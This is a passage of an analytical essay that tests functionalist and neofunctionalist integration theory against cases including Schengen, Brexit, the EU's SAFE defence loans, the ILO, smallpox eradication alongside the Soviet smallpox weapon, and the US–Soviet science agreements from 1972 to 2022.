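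In 1985 five Community governments agreed at Schengen, outside the Community's institutions, to remove border checks, an example of what Schmitter called spill-around. In 1990 the Community's members signed a convention in Dublin on which state should handle an asylum claim. The Treaty of Amsterdam of 1997 then brought visas, borders and asylum under Community law, which raised the level of authority as well as the scope of integration. These agreements restrain governments politically, since a participating government can no longer decide entirely alone who may enter its territory. But governments loosen this restraint under pressure, and several have brought back checks at internal borders since large numbers of refugees arrived in 2015.

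Governments sometimes foresee spillover and resist it. In the same Amsterdam negotiations, some members saw advantages in a common policy on foreign trade in services, but feared that the Commission would use it to liberalise services inside the Community and to regulate matters reserved to the member states. According to Niemann and Schmitter, this fear contributed to their refusal to accept the policy. Spillover is therefore most likely when governments either fail to foresee it or want the first step so much that they accept the later ones. Rivals who distrust each other would be much more suspicious of a first step than these partners were.

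### Bargains between governments

The historian Alan Milward and the political scientist Andrew Moravcsik reject the idea that integration mostly drives itself. In Moravcsik's account, changes in the world economy first give each country interests of its own. Governments then bargain, and those that need an agreement least get the most from it. Finally, governments delegate some powers to common bodies so that each can trust the others to keep their word.

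On this view, the common market of 1957 came from a shift in trade. Rich countries had begun to trade manufactured goods with one another instead of mainly buying raw materials from poorer ones, and most of this shift took place before the Community had finished cutting its tariffs. Moravcsik also finds that governments' positions barely changed in forty years. France kept asking for subsidised markets for its farm surpluses, and Germany for freer trade in industrial goods. Ministers even foresaw the farm policy's costly overproduction, which scholars often cite as an unintended consequence, and accepted it because lower subsidies would have been unpopular.

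Niemann and Schmitter answer that intergovernmentalists look at isolated treaty negotiations and treat each one as a new round of the same struggle for power. Between treaties, officials and interest groups learn what the common institutions can do for them, so they may want different things by the next negotiation. Haas was more conciliatory. Rosamond recounts that Haas thought Moravcsik's core assumptions were identical to his own and could not understand why Moravcsik worked so hard to keep the two theories apart.

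If Haas was right about that, the dispute is about where the interests come from. Moravcsik has the better evidence for the 1950s, because the common market followed existing trade interests and departed from the method that spillover was supposed to extend. The neofunctionalists have the better evidence on the Court and on borders, where the later rules are hard to explain without the earlier ones. Moravcsik also complains that Haas counted any new step as support for his theory, whatever form it took. The Economic Community's weaker powers should have troubled Haas, but he widened his definition of "supranational" to include them.

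### Reconciliation before integration

Both accounts begin too late to explain why France and West Germany were willing to cooperate. The French government had realized that it could not keep Germany weak without American support, so it chose to bind the new state into a common system while it still could. Adenauer wanted equal standing and a firm place in the West. Schuman announced the political purpose before any technical work began, and both governments had decided to reconcile before the High Authority made its first decision.

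A diplomatic history, *The United States and the Schuman Plan* (2009), describes the Community as the product of familiar political bargains in which France sought to limit the competitive advantages of German heavy industry. Using archives in five countries, Leucht (2008) traces the treaty to networks of policy-makers on both sides of the Atlantic. France also did not have to rely on a coal authority for protection against West Germany, because NATO was in place and American troops were stationed there.

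The Community may still have made the reconciliation safer. Alter and Steinberg, who doubt it changed the steel industry much, accept that it reassured Germany's neighbours. They cite the historian John Gillingham, who believed the Schuman Plan ended the contest for control of heavy industry that had wrecked earlier attempts to reorganise the continent. In this case, technical cooperation helped two governments trust a political choice they had already made.

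### Brexit

In 1958 Haas also described a "geographical spillover", using Britain as his example. According to Niemann and Schmitter, he thought that fear of isolation and of losing access to continental markets was drawing the British towards the Community. Britain joined in 1973. In June 2016 its voters chose by 52 to 48 per cent to leave the European Union, and on 31 January 2020 it left both the Union and Euratom.

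Britain's departure from the EU was full spillback for Britain, which withdrew from both common policies and the authority of common institutions. The scope of those policies and the level of that authority hardly changed for the other 27 members. Schmitter's outcomes describe what members decide together, so they fit the departure of one member less well.

Free movement of persons, which had given continental governments strong reasons to integrate further, was one of the main grievances of those who voted to leave. Early neofunctionalists assumed that the public would go along with integration, which was reasonable for freight rates but less so for migration, which voters notice. Most large businesses wanted Britain to stay, but their interests did not decide the matter. Economic interdependence did not prevent Britain from leaving, but it made leaving more expensive and complicated, and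 it affected the terms. To avoid checks on the land border with Ireland, for example, Northern Ireland kept many of the Union's rules on goods.

### Joint money for defence since 2022

Seventy years after the Defence Community failed, the Union began to spend common money on arms. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, it helped pay for weapons for the Ukrainian army, and in 2023 it began subsidising ammunition production and joint purchases. A much larger scheme, Security Action for Europe (SAFE), entered into force on 29 May 2025. According to the Council of the EU, it offers member states up to €150 billion in defence loans, funded by bonds the Union issues.

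Nineteen states applied. Euronews (2025) listed the largest provisional shares as €43.7 billion for Poland, €16.7 billion for Romania and €16.2 billion each for France and Hungary. Payment has been slower than adoption. By 7 November 2026, Großwald's *SAFE* (2026), an unofficial tracker, counted 16 signed loan agreements and almost €13.5 billion paid to 11 states. Hungary's plan had shrunk to €5.4 billion.

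An outside threat explains the timing better than spillover does. Decades of economic integration had produced little joint spending on defence, and most of the change came within about three years of the invasion. Growing doubts about American protection in 2025 added urgency. Governments also put speed ahead of joint buying when the two conflicted. SAFE is meant to encourage countries to buy arms together, but the European Commission temporarily allows loans for purchases by single states as well, because of "current geopolitical realities".

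Earlier integration does help explain how they could act so fast. OSW's *Imperfect balance* (2025), an analysis from a Warsaw research institute, notes that the regulation passed in about two months, under a procedure that did not need the European Parliament's approval. The Commission already had a system for issuing common debt, which it had used on a large scale after the 2020 pandemic. Without that system and a staff used to running common programmes, the same threat would probably have led to slower, more separate responses.

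The failure of the Defence Community in 1954 also shows that an outside threat is not enough to produce defence integration. Western Europe feared the Soviet Union then, and Washington pressed hard for the Community, yet France rejected it. The trust that members have built since may explain part of why SAFE succeeded. But the Defence Community would have merged armies, while SAFE only lends money, so SAFE may have succeeded largely because it required less of its members. Revised versions of neofunctionalism can accommodate either explanation, since they include "exogenous" spillover, which starts with outside events. Under these versions, however, integration prompted by an outside threat no longer counts as evidence against the theory.

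The loans were cheap, but they still caused a dispute over sovereignty in Poland, the country that stood to gain most. Notes from Poland's *EU approves €44 billion in SAFE defence loans for Poland* (2026) describes how the right-wing opposition urged President Karol Nawrocki to try to block the money. Poland still received the first payment, of €6.6 billion. The conditions attached to the loans concern how governments spend them. Under the rules in the European Parliament's *Security Action for Europe (SAFE)*, for example, parts made anywhere other than the Union, Ukraine and a few associated countries may make up no more than 35 per cent of a product's cost. The scheme is meant to strengthen countries' armed forces, and it sets no limit on their size or use.

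## International agencies for labour, health and development

The specialised agencies of the United Nations are closer to what Mitrany proposed than the European Communities were, since the Communities covered a single region and many of their founders already wanted a political union. Each UN agency works in one field, such as labour or health, and almost any state can join, including states that are enemies of each other. The agencies are therefore a better test of his claim that such bodies would win people's support and make war less likely.

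### Haas's study of the International Labour Organization

The peace treaties of 1919 created the International Labour Organization (ILO), which is older than the UN. Each member country sends two delegates from its government, one from its employers and one from its trade unions, and the four can vote against one another. The delegates adopt conventions on matters such as working hours, but a convention binds only the countries that ratify it.

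In *Beyond the Nation-State* (1964), Haas tested functionalism on the ILO, asking whether the practical work of international organisations was leading towards a system that would supersede nation-states. Ruggie and three co-authors write in their introduction to a reissue of the book (2008) that Haas chose the ILO for its long record and because it dealt with the same relations between labour and capital that had mattered in European integration. He had meant to compare it with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, but his young son developed bronchitis during the Geneva winter and the family went home early, so the book studies only one agency.

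Haas coded more than forty years of International Labour Organization (ILO) conventions and examined how far the ILO's members and staff agreed on its purpose and how independently its head and secretariat could act. The ILO had produced a substantial body of labour law and had drawn unions and employers' associations into a cross-border network. But as Ruggie and colleagues report, the conventions had few of the consequences the theory predicted, and Haas later turned to looser forms of international cooperation.

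The ILO's tasks grew over time. Industrial countries founded it partly to stop competitors from undercutting them with poor working conditions. By the time of *The International Labor Organization in a Changing World* (1957), its main emphasis was on helping poorer countries develop their economies and raise productivity, and it had moved further into human rights. Since 1951 a special committee has examined complaints that governments suppress trade unions, even when those governments have not ratified the relevant conventions. This gave the ILO slightly more authority, but the committee can only make recommendations.

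Ruggie's introduction attributes the lack of further authority to the members' politics. Governments, employers and workers had no common ideology and wanted different things, which left the staff little room to lead. The Soviet Union's return in 1954 made this worse, because its "employers" managed state enterprises and many Western employers refused to accept them as colleagues. The members could still agree on what the political scientist Robert Cox called the "lowest common denominator of neutral technical services". On Schmitter's measures, scope rose but the level of authority barely changed, so spill-around is the closest of his outcomes.

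The ILO should have been a favourable case for neofunctionalism because, unlike most other UN agencies, it gives votes to the interest groups that the theory expects to press for more integration. German steelmakers and union leaders had both seen benefits in the Coal and Steel Community. The groups in the ILO shared an institution but had no similar bargain to defend.

### Sewell's study of the development lenders

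Two years after Haas's book, Sewell's *Functionalism and World Politics* (1966) examined four bodies that financed economic development: the World Bank, its affiliates the International Finance Corporation and the International Development Association, and the UN Special Fund. All four had grown considerably in participating countries and in spending. Baehr (1967), in a Dutch review of the book, notes that Sewell counted this growth in the functionalists' favour.

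The functionalists had also expected the members to change their attitudes, but Sewell found little sign of this. Governments were guided much more by their position in the Cold War than by the needs of poor countries. The Soviet Union and its allies opposed the World Bank's work. Much of the Bank's relative success came from its voting system, which gave votes in proportion to financial contributions and so let a small group of Western countries decide its policy.

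That struggle for control also explains part of the growth. During the 1950s poorer countries asked for a large UN development fund, in which they would have had more say than in the World Bank. The United States and Britain resisted. The two sides eventually compromised on the Special Fund, which paid mainly for surveys and training, and the International Development Association, which lends on easy terms but belongs to the World Bank. Anyone who counted only agencies and budgets could mistake this growth for functional spillover.

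Sewell's main complaint about functionalism was "its inadequate consideration of the nature and operation of politics". Experts must choose which projects to fund, and that choice is political even when an engineer makes it. He thought that truly applying functionalist ideas would require an international income tax on individuals, or compulsory payments by all member states. Sixty years later, governments still negotiate their contributions to the International Development Association every few years. Baehr reports that Sewell admitted that his evidence was limited, since he had studied only one kind of agency and the programmes were still young.

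### How rivals eradicated smallpox

The World Health Organization (WHO) provides a much better example of what Mitrany hoped for. The Soviet Union stopped taking part in 1949, complaining about the organisation's work and its cost, and returned only in the late 1950s. In 1958 its deputy health minister, the virologist Viktor Zhdanov, proposed that the WHO eradicate smallpox worldwide. The disease killed up to a third of the people who caught its more severe form. The Soviet Union had stopped its spread at home in the 1930s but had to continue vaccinating because travellers kept bringing it back from Asia. The United States was in a similar position, so eradication would benefit both countries at neither's expense.

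The WHO's members accepted the goal of eradicating smallpox in 1959 but gave it little money. The United States was more interested in malaria. In 1966 the members narrowly approved a special budget of about $2.4 million for the following year, when smallpox was still infecting an estimated 10 to 15 million people annually. The American epidemiologist Donald Henderson led the intensified programme. The Soviet Union donated well over a billion doses of freeze-dried vaccine, which survived hot climates better than the older liquid kind. The United States paid for a campaign in twenty countries of West and Central Africa and sent many of the specialists who ran it.

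At first the programme relied on vaccinating at least 80 per cent of each population. In eastern Nigeria in late 1966, the American doctor William Foege and his colleagues did not have enough vaccine, so they looked for outbreaks, isolated the patients and vaccinated the people around them. The method worked because smallpox has no animal host, causes a visible rash and usually spreads through close contact. The vaccine can also protect someone who receives it within a few days of exposure. A team that found cases quickly could stop the virus from spreading even where most people had never been vaccinated. Other countries adopted this approach alongside mass vaccination.

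The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in October 1977. Expert commissions then went from country to country, checking records and searching for hidden cases. A global commission certified eradication in December 1979, and the WHO's members declared it in May 1980. The intensified programme had cost about $300 million, roughly a third of it from international sources. The two superpowers had kept cooperating on it through the Vietnam War and the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia. The programme also encouraged the WHO to take on more, including a childhood vaccination programme in 1974 and a campaign against polio in 1988. Neither gave the organisation power over what its members did with dangerous viruses.

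### The Soviet smallpox weapon

Throughout the campaign the Soviet military was developing smallpox as a weapon. Ken Alibek, deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons organisation Biopreparat until he emigrated in 1992, later described an order to keep a stockpile of 20 tonnes of the virus. He said the military's preferred strain came from India, where a Soviet team had collected it while helping with eradication. Igor Domaradskij, a microbiologist in the weapons programme, wrote in his memoirs that Zhdanov himself chaired the secret scientific council that guided its research in the 1970s. Much of this account comes from former insiders, but President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that an illegal biological weapons programme had existed.

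In 1971 smallpox broke out in Aralsk, a Soviet port on the Aral Sea. Ten people fell ill and three died. The authorities sealed off the city and vaccinated nearly 50,000 people. Although the Soviet Union was a leading partner in the smallpox eradication campaign, it hid the outbreak from the WHO and its other members. The first patient had been on a research ship that sailed near Vozrozhdeniya Island, where the military tested biological weapons. Pyotr Burgasov, a former senior Soviet health official, said thirty years later that a test there had caused the outbreak. Some scientists doubt his account.

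The eradication programme gave the WHO no means of discovering the weapon. Its teams needed access to villages, clinics and patients, and did not need to enter military laboratories. After 1980 the WHO asked laboratories to destroy their samples or send them to one of two approved centres, in Atlanta and Moscow, but it relied on governments to declare what they held. In 1994 Russia moved its approved collection to Vector, a Siberian institute that had helped to develop the weapon.

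Eradicating smallpox even made the Soviet weapon more useful, because countries stopped routine vaccination and each new generation grew up without immunity. Alibek claimed that Soviet leaders saw this as a military opportunity. The campaign was still worthwhile, because it ended a disease that had killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century, and no one is known to have used the Soviet weapon in war.

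The political restraint on biological weapons in these years did not come from cooperation on smallpox. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, after a review in which his advisers questioned its military value. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, came from negotiations between governments and had no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then expanded its programme. Smallpox therefore separates the two questions about technical cooperation unusually clearly, because the two rivals completed a major joint task while the Soviet Union accepted no effective limit on turning the same disease into a weapon. Two governments could similarly work together to keep AI out of terrorists' hands while continuing to build AI weapons of their own.

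### Withdrawals from the agencies

Political conflict has also damaged the agencies' technical work. In 1970 the ILO's new director-general appointed a Soviet official as one of his deputies, and the US Congress withheld American dues. Williams (2020), in *The Will to Develop Isn't Enough*, traces the years of American threats that followed. Washington objected that the ILO criticised some countries' labour practices while sparing communist ones, and that it spent time on political disputes such as the one over Israel. The United States left in November 1977, taking about a quarter of the budget with it, and returned in 1980.

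This fits Hoffmann's warning that a quarrel over high politics can spoil cooperation on welfare. It is also a fault in Mitrany's design. If an agency's authority comes only from its function, a government that loses interest in the function, or thinks a rival has captured the agency, has little reason to stay. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, at the end of 1984, returned in 2003, left again in 2018 and returned in 2023. In July 2025 it announced a third departure, due to take effect at the end of December 2026.

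President Trump began withdrawing the United States from the WHO on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. In his order, he criticised the organisation's handling of the Covid-19 pandemic and its failure to show independence from its members' politics, and objected to the United States paying far more than China. The last complaint is about unfair returns, which Schmitter thought could drive a member to leave. The withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026. Earlier that month, Trump had ordered withdrawal from 66 more international bodies, including the UN's climate convention and its population fund.

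The remaining WHO members have continued without the United States. In May 2025 they approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027, about a fifth less than originally proposed. They also adopted an agreement on preparing for future pandemics, which gives the WHO's secretariat no authority to change national laws or order measures such as lockdowns. Even after a pandemic that killed millions of people, governments were willing to expand the WHO's tasks but not its authority over national policy.

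### Do shared memberships reduce conflict?

Evidence from a few agencies cannot settle whether international organisations make their members more peaceful, so political scientists have also compared large numbers of countries. They usually treat each pair of countries in each year as one observation. They count the organisations to which both belong and record whether the two had a militarised dispute, meaning that one threatened, displayed or used force against the other. About 190 countries form nearly 18,000 pairs, so even a few decades provide hundreds of thousands of observations, most of which contain no dispute.

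The results conflict. *Do Intergovernmental Organizations Promote Peace?* (Boehmer, Gartzke and Nordstrom, 2004) argues that simply counting organisations hides important differences between them. It distinguishes among bodies that do little more than hold meetings, those with a working bureaucracy, and those that can mediate, arbitrate or punish. *The Influence of International Organizations on Militarized Dispute Initiation and Duration* (Shannon, Morey and Boehmke, 2010) looks separately at whether disputes begin and how long they last. On this point, its results match those of the earlier paper, with the benefit confined to the most highly structured organisations.

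Pevehouse and Russett (2006), in *Democratic International Governmental Organizations Promote Peace*, divided organisations by their members instead. They accepted that earlier research had linked peace more reliably to democracy and trade than to international organisations. They argued that the organisations that promote peace are those made up largely of democracies, because these bodies make members' promises more credible, help to settle disputes and accustom governments to peaceful behaviour.

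All these studies, like statistical studies of whether water treaties prevent conflict, face the problem that friendly states join more organisations together. Suppose that 1,000 friendly pairs of states each share 40 organisations and together have 5 disputes a year, while 1,000 hostile pairs each share 20 and together have 30 disputes. The friendly pairs would have twice as many shared memberships and a sixth as many disputes even if membership had no effect. Neighbouring states can bias the results the other way, because they join the same regional bodies and also have more to fight about. Researchers adjust for distance, alliances, trade and type of government, but they have no good measure of how much two governments already trust each other. The problem is especially serious for organisations of democracies, whose members tend to be on good terms before they join.

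The more favourable findings also give little reason for optimism about the United States and China. The two countries belong to many of the same organizations, but few of these are made up mainly of democracies. One of the most highly structured, the World Trade Organization, has had no working appeals court since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. The studies also measure threats and uses of force rather than military strength, so two rivals that both built up their arsenals but avoided every dispute would count as a success.

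## US–Soviet science agreements and what happened to them after 1979

The smallpox campaign ran through an international agency, but in the 1970s the two superpowers also cooperated directly, and this time their leaders openly hoped for political benefits. President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, launched eleven agreements at three summits. The first summit, in Moscow in May 1972, produced agreements on science and technology, the environment, health and space. The Washington summit of 1973 added agriculture, atomic energy, transport and the oceans, and a second Moscow summit in 1974 added energy, housing and the artificial heart.

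American and Soviet scientists had been visiting each other in small numbers since a 1958 general exchange agreement. Under the new agreements they would also work on problems together.

### Commissions, working groups and budgets

Each agreement had a commission or committee of officials from both countries. The one for science and technology met about once a year, alternately in Washington and Moscow, and chose among projects that working groups of specialists had proposed. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the early results. The working groups suggested 54 topics, and by the end of 1973 the commission had approved 44 projects, including some in new fields. The environmental agreement had 17 working groups covering 109 topics.

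Most of this was still talk. Thirteen months after the water resources specialists agreed on a schedule, they had exchanged no information. The Americans sent a letter in May 1973, the Soviet side replied in August, and the translation reached the right office at the end of September. Both sides also guarded their advantages. After Soviet officials refused three times to let Americans visit a large dam, the United States turned down a Soviet request to see the Grand Coulee Dam. The Soviet visitors then approached an American company that had supplied equipment for the dam and got a two-day tour.

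Nobody knew the programme's total cost, because most agencies paid for it out of their ordinary budgets. GAO put spending on the environmental agreement at about $500,000 up to September 1973. The number of people involved was also small. In the mid-1970s the two academies of sciences, which ran a separate exchange, each sent researchers abroad for up to 167 person-months a year, equivalent to about 14 people working full-time.

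Some projects were much larger. One involved magnetohydrodynamics, a way of generating electricity by passing very hot, electrically conducting gas through a magnetic field. The Soviet Union spent about $20 million on a test facility built for the joint work. The United States contributed a $4 million superconducting magnet and spent roughly $10 million on a channel for the gas, which it planned to test in a Soviet pilot plant.

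### Kissinger's web of interests

Nixon told Congress in June 1972 that cooperation would give both countries "a steadily growing vested interest in the maintenance of good relations". Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, made this idea part of a wider policy. Trade, credits, scientific exchanges and arms talks would create ties between the two countries, and a Soviet government that valued those ties would hesitate to risk them. Kissinger told a Senate committee in 1974 that Moscow might become more aware of what it would lose by returning to confrontation.

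Haas and Kissinger both expected cooperation to change what governments wanted, but they disagreed about who would drive the change. In Haas's theory, interest groups and the officials of a common institution push leaders further than they had meant to go. In Kissinger's approach, the leaders themselves directed the process. Before the Moscow summit, in his *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Kissinger listed seven agreements that should be ready to announce and suggested that Nixon would probably want to sign the one on space himself. The joint commissions had no independent staff to push for more cooperation and no authority over either government. By the end of 1973, more than 40 American companies had signed or were negotiating cooperation deals with Moscow, but Soviet enterprises and institutes could not organise against their own government's foreign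 policy.

The web was also a threat, because Washington could withdraw what it had offered. But carrying out the threat would destroy the stake that was supposed to restrain Moscow, and if the United States did not carry it out, Soviet leaders would learn that they could misbehave without consequences.

Defenders of the policy can argue that it was never fairly tested. In 1974 Congress made normal tariffs for Soviet goods depend on whether the Soviet Union allowed free emigration, and the Soviet government then refused to bring a trade agreement into force. That removed much of the economic incentive for Soviet restraint, and the science agreements were too weak to replace it.

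The arms limits of the period did not grow out of joint science. Nixon and Brezhnev signed a five-year freeze on missile launchers and a treaty restricting missile defences at the 1972 summit, before the new projects had begun. At the same summit, representatives of the two navies signed rules to prevent dangerous manoeuvres near each other's ships. Those rules restrained conduct directly, and the navies kept meeting to review them in the early 1980s, while much of the scientific cooperation was collapsing.

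### Apollo–Soyuz

The showpiece was a joint space flight. According to *The Partnership*, NASA's history of the project, Nixon called it the most dramatic of the planned ventures in space. On 17 July 1975 an American Apollo craft docked with a Soviet Soyuz, and the commanders, Thomas Stafford and Alexei Leonov, shook hands through the open hatch. The craft stayed together for nearly two days.

Apollo's cabin contained pure oxygen at about a third of normal air pressure, while Soyuz carried ordinary air at normal pressure, so anyone moving straight from Soyuz to Apollo risked decompression sickness. The Americans built an airlock between the two craft, and the Soviet crew lowered the pressure in Soyuz. Engineers from both countries also designed a docking mechanism that let either craft take the active role.

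The United States spent roughly a quarter of a billion dollars on the Apollo-Soyuz mission, about 500 times what it had spent on the environmental agreement by late 1973. GAO thought the project showed that the two sides could overcome the delays and misunderstandings that held up their other work. But it noted that the new docking system, meant to let one country rescue the other's astronauts, would not fit America's next spacecraft, the Space Shuttle. The two governments later discussed docking the Shuttle with a Soviet Salyut station but never did so, and their next joint docking took place in 1995.

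Apollo–Soyuz had no visible effect on how the two powers competed elsewhere. Within months of the flight, the Soviet Union was helping to supply Cuban troops in Angola's civil war. This is not surprising, since Soviet leaders would have lost some prestige if the space project had ended, but almost nothing that their security or economy depended on.

### Afghanistan and the scientists' boycott

Some American scientists withdrew from the exchanges before their government did. In 1978 Soviet courts gave long sentences to Yuri Orlov, a physicist, and Anatoly Shcharansky, a computer specialist, who had both monitored their government's human rights record. About 2,400 scientists joined a campaign to suspend contact with the Soviet Union until it released them. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and in January 1980 the authorities banished Andrei Sakharov, the country's best-known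 physicist and dissident, to the closed city of Gorky.

In February 1980, the US National Academy of Sciences suspended joint seminars, workshops and new projects for six months, and it later extended the ban until 1985. Individual scientists could still decide, according to their own consciences, whether to make visits. According to the National Research Council's *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004), a history of the academies' contacts, the Academy exempted a new series of private arms control talks because it considered them too important to stop.

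The American scientists' divided response is a problem for neofunctionalism, which expects people who take part in cooperation to defend it. Many of the Americans working on heart disease and cancer did defend it, arguing that medical work mattered most when relations were bad. But two members of the arthritis programme resigned for reasons of conscience, and other scientists refused to travel. American and Soviet researchers shared methods and causal beliefs, but the Americans also believed that a scientist should be free to criticise the government, and for some of them this mattered more than continuing the work.

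President Jimmy Carter's science adviser, Frank Press, told a congressional hearing, *The Helsinki Forum and East-West Scientific Exchange* (1980), that Washington would cut activities but keep the agreements themselves. It postponed high-level meetings and allowed low-level exchanges only if they had a specific scientific value for the United States or a humanitarian purpose, such as improving health or preventing pollution. It also decided not to ship the channel for the magnetohydrodynamics project, and the channel went into storage. Soviet engineers had used the project's American magnet only seven times. The two governments had together invested more than $30 million in the project, but this did not give them enough reason to protect it.

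### After martial law in Poland

President Ronald Reagan went further after Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981. He held Moscow responsible and let the agreements on space, energy, and science and technology lapse in 1982. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983, killing all 269 people on board, the United States stopped negotiating to renew the transport agreement.

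The cuts fell unevenly, according to State Department papers in the Reagan Library's *Treaties & Agreements* folder. The percentages below compare American participation in 1982 with 1979, except the figure for space, which compares all bilateral exchanges in the first half of 1980 with the first half of 1979.

| Agreement | Signed | Remaining activity | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy | 1973 | 75% | Renewed |
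| Health and artificial heart | 1972 and 1974 | 54% | Extended to 1987 |
| Transport | 1973 | 50% | Suspended in 1983 |
| Environment | 1972 | 45% | Extended to 1987 |
| Space | 1972 | About 30% | Lapsed in 1982, replaced in 1987 |
| Agriculture | 1973 | 21% | Nearly inactive, revived in 1985 |
| Science and technology | 1972 | 11% | Lapsed in 1982 |
| Oceans | 1973 | 5% | Extended to 1984 |
| Energy | 1974 | 0% | Lapsed in 1982 |
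| Housing | 1974 | No figure | Renewed |

According to the same papers, activity under the surviving agreements had fallen below 20 per cent of the 1979 level. Most of the separate figures are higher, so the overall figure probably measures something broader than American participation.

The environmental agreement survived partly because the administration decided to extend it in November 1981, a few weeks before Poland declared martial law. The agencies involved also had good reasons to keep it. American specialists gained most from work on nature conservation, climate and earthquake prediction, often because Soviet institutes had unique data or could provide a research ship. The specialists could also visit parts of the Soviet Union that few Westerners saw. The work carried little military risk, and it cost the American government only $195,500 in the 1982 financial year. Three young Siberian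 tigers from Moscow zoos reached the United States under the agreement in August 1983.

But usefulness alone did not protect an agreement. American officials later described space as one of the few fields in which the United States had clearly benefited more than the Soviet Union, yet Reagan let the space agreement lapse. Space cooperation was well known, so ending it sent a message, and ending joint research on heart disease would have been harder to defend in public.

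Cooperation also declined under the agreements that remained in force. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States refused to hold the annual meetings of the environmental committee, and a ban on high-level contacts later stopped it from naming a new co-chair. Soviet officials complained that this made it harder to get money for exchanges. The number of Soviet visitors under the environmental agreement fell from 69 to 37 in a single year. By early 1984 the State Department admitted that it had kept the structure of five agreements "while watching them atrophy". By Schmitter's measures this was spillback, although some of the agreements stayed in force.

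A few projects outlived the space agreement that had created them. In December 1983, more than a year after the agreement lapsed, a Soviet satellite carried American equipment for a biology experiment. The Soviet Union also joined the United States, Canada and France in a satellite system that picks up distress signals from ships and aircraft, and which has since helped rescue tens of thousands of people. Each partner could do this narrow task better with the others' satellites, and they didn't need to settle any wider dispute to do it.

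### Scientific value and leaks

Officials and scientists reviewed the exchanges constantly. In 1977, for example, Press asked the National Academy of Sciences to assess the science and technology agreement before its first term ran out, which led to the National Research Council's *Review of the US/USSR Agreement on Cooperation* (1977). By the early 1980s American bodies had carried out more than 25 evaluations. According to the National Research Council's summary of them, the best projects had narrow aims and partners of roughly equal skill. Theoretical physics and mathematics did well because Soviet researchers were excellent at both. Catherine Ailes and Arthur Pardee found similarly mixed results in their 1986 book on the science and technology agreement. In *Science, Technology and Superpowers*, a review of the book, Carey reports that a few of the agreement's eleven working groups quickly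 produced respectable results, several achieved little, and some late starters had barely begun when the agreement ended.

The medical work produced some of the clearest results. By 1980 the two countries had jointly studied 175 possible cancer drugs, and 71 of them showed significant activity against tumours. Press also told Congress that Soviet methods of treating waste water would have cost $55 million to develop in the United States, and that Soviet data on nuclear fusion had saved about $10 million. He was defending the programme at the time, and his estimates depended on guesses about what Americans would have done without it. The Congressional Research Service (1977) observed that scientists would probably have found ways to cooperate without the agreement it examined, though the agreement helped them do so and brought political credit.

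Critics worried more about what the Soviet Union was learning. Early on, GAO found that several American project leaders expected the Soviets to gain more. The Congressional Research Service (1982) gave members of Congress documents on the loss of American technology, including a Central Intelligence Agency report on Soviet efforts to acquire it. The Heritage Foundation's *US Soviet Academic Exchanges No Longer Should Favor Moscow* (1986) argued that the Soviet Union had benefited more throughout.

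The evidence on military secrets is more reassuring. A National Academy of Sciences panel under Dale Corson of Cornell University reported in 1982 that Soviet agencies had acquired a great deal of American technology, much of it useful for weapons, but very little of it through universities and open science. But the panel also found that some Soviet visitors had come with instructions to gather information outside their agreed field. The State Department told Congress that intelligence agencies reviewed proposed exchanges and seldom saw a risk, and that officials changed or cancelled the few that worried them. At least one exchange benefited the American military. An American participant in a polymer concrete project used what it learned from Soviet researchers to win a contract to build bases for the MX, a new American nuclear missile.

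The evaluators thought leaks were rare largely because the two countries had avoided cooperating on militarily important subjects. That choice also limited the cooperation's political value, since work on heart disease and forest insects could do little to help the two sides control their weapons.

### Did the contacts pay off under Gorbachev?

Cooperation recovered in the mid-1980s as relations improved. The National Academy of Sciences resumed its full programme in 1985, the year Mikhail Gorbachev took power. That June, the two governments agreed to revive the farm agreement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Revive Farm Accord Frozen Over Afghanistan*. Sakharov returned from exile in December 1986. The two governments signed a new space agreement in April 1987, and The Scientist's *U.S.-Soviet Space Talks Open* describes how specialists promptly resumed joint work on space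 medicine.

The National Research Council claims that the earlier contacts "undoubtedly contributed to the eventual unraveling of the Soviet Union". Soviet visitors saw open debate in American laboratories and personal computers on ordinary desks, while Soviet schools had almost no computers. Some began to doubt that central planning could keep up. The council's claim is plausible, and there are individual examples. Alexander Yakovlev, one of the main thinkers behind Gorbachev's reforms, had studied at Columbia University in 1958 and 1959. But he went under the older exchange agreement, and a fellow exchange student, Oleg Kalugin, was a KGB officer who went on to a long career in espionage.

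The claim is also hard to test. The National Research Council belongs to the organisation that ran many of these exchanges, and it does not compare officials who took part with similar officials who did not. Soviet leaders had other ways to learn that their economy was falling behind, including their own statistics and intelligence reports. The Russian historian Yungblud makes a more modest claim in *The Way to the Rubicon* (2022), that the agreements of 1972 to 1974 gave the two powers' competition a new direction but did not guarantee that their political systems would converge.

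The timing suggests that cooperation followed politics. It expanded with détente in 1972, shrank after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, martial law in Poland and the shooting down of a Korean airliner, and grew again when relations improved. But cooperation could still have had a delayed effect if people who met in the 1970s kept their ideas and used them once a leader was willing to listen. The strongest evidence for this comes from arms control, especially from the seismologists who argued that outsiders could detect secret nuclear tests. Most of the eleven agreements gave scientists no comparable expertise on a question that leaders needed to settle.

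The academies' private talks on arms control began in 1981 and continued through the decade's worst years of US–Soviet relations, giving experts on both sides a place to discuss problems that official negotiators also faced. If the contacts of this period helped bring about restraint, these talks are a more likely cause than the joint work on housing or agriculture. But because the talks dealt with weapons from the start, any influence they had would not show that cooperation on harmless subjects spreads to dangerous ones.

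### The wind-down of 2022

After the Soviet collapse, American and Russian scientists worked together on a much larger scale, and Russia became a main partner in the International Space Station. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 ended much of this cooperation. The day after the invasion, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology left its partnership with Skoltech, a research university near Moscow. In June the White House told government agencies and their laboratories to wind down research with institutions tied to the Russian government. They could finish projects that had begun before the invasion but could not start new ones. Universities and companies outside the government could make their own decisions.

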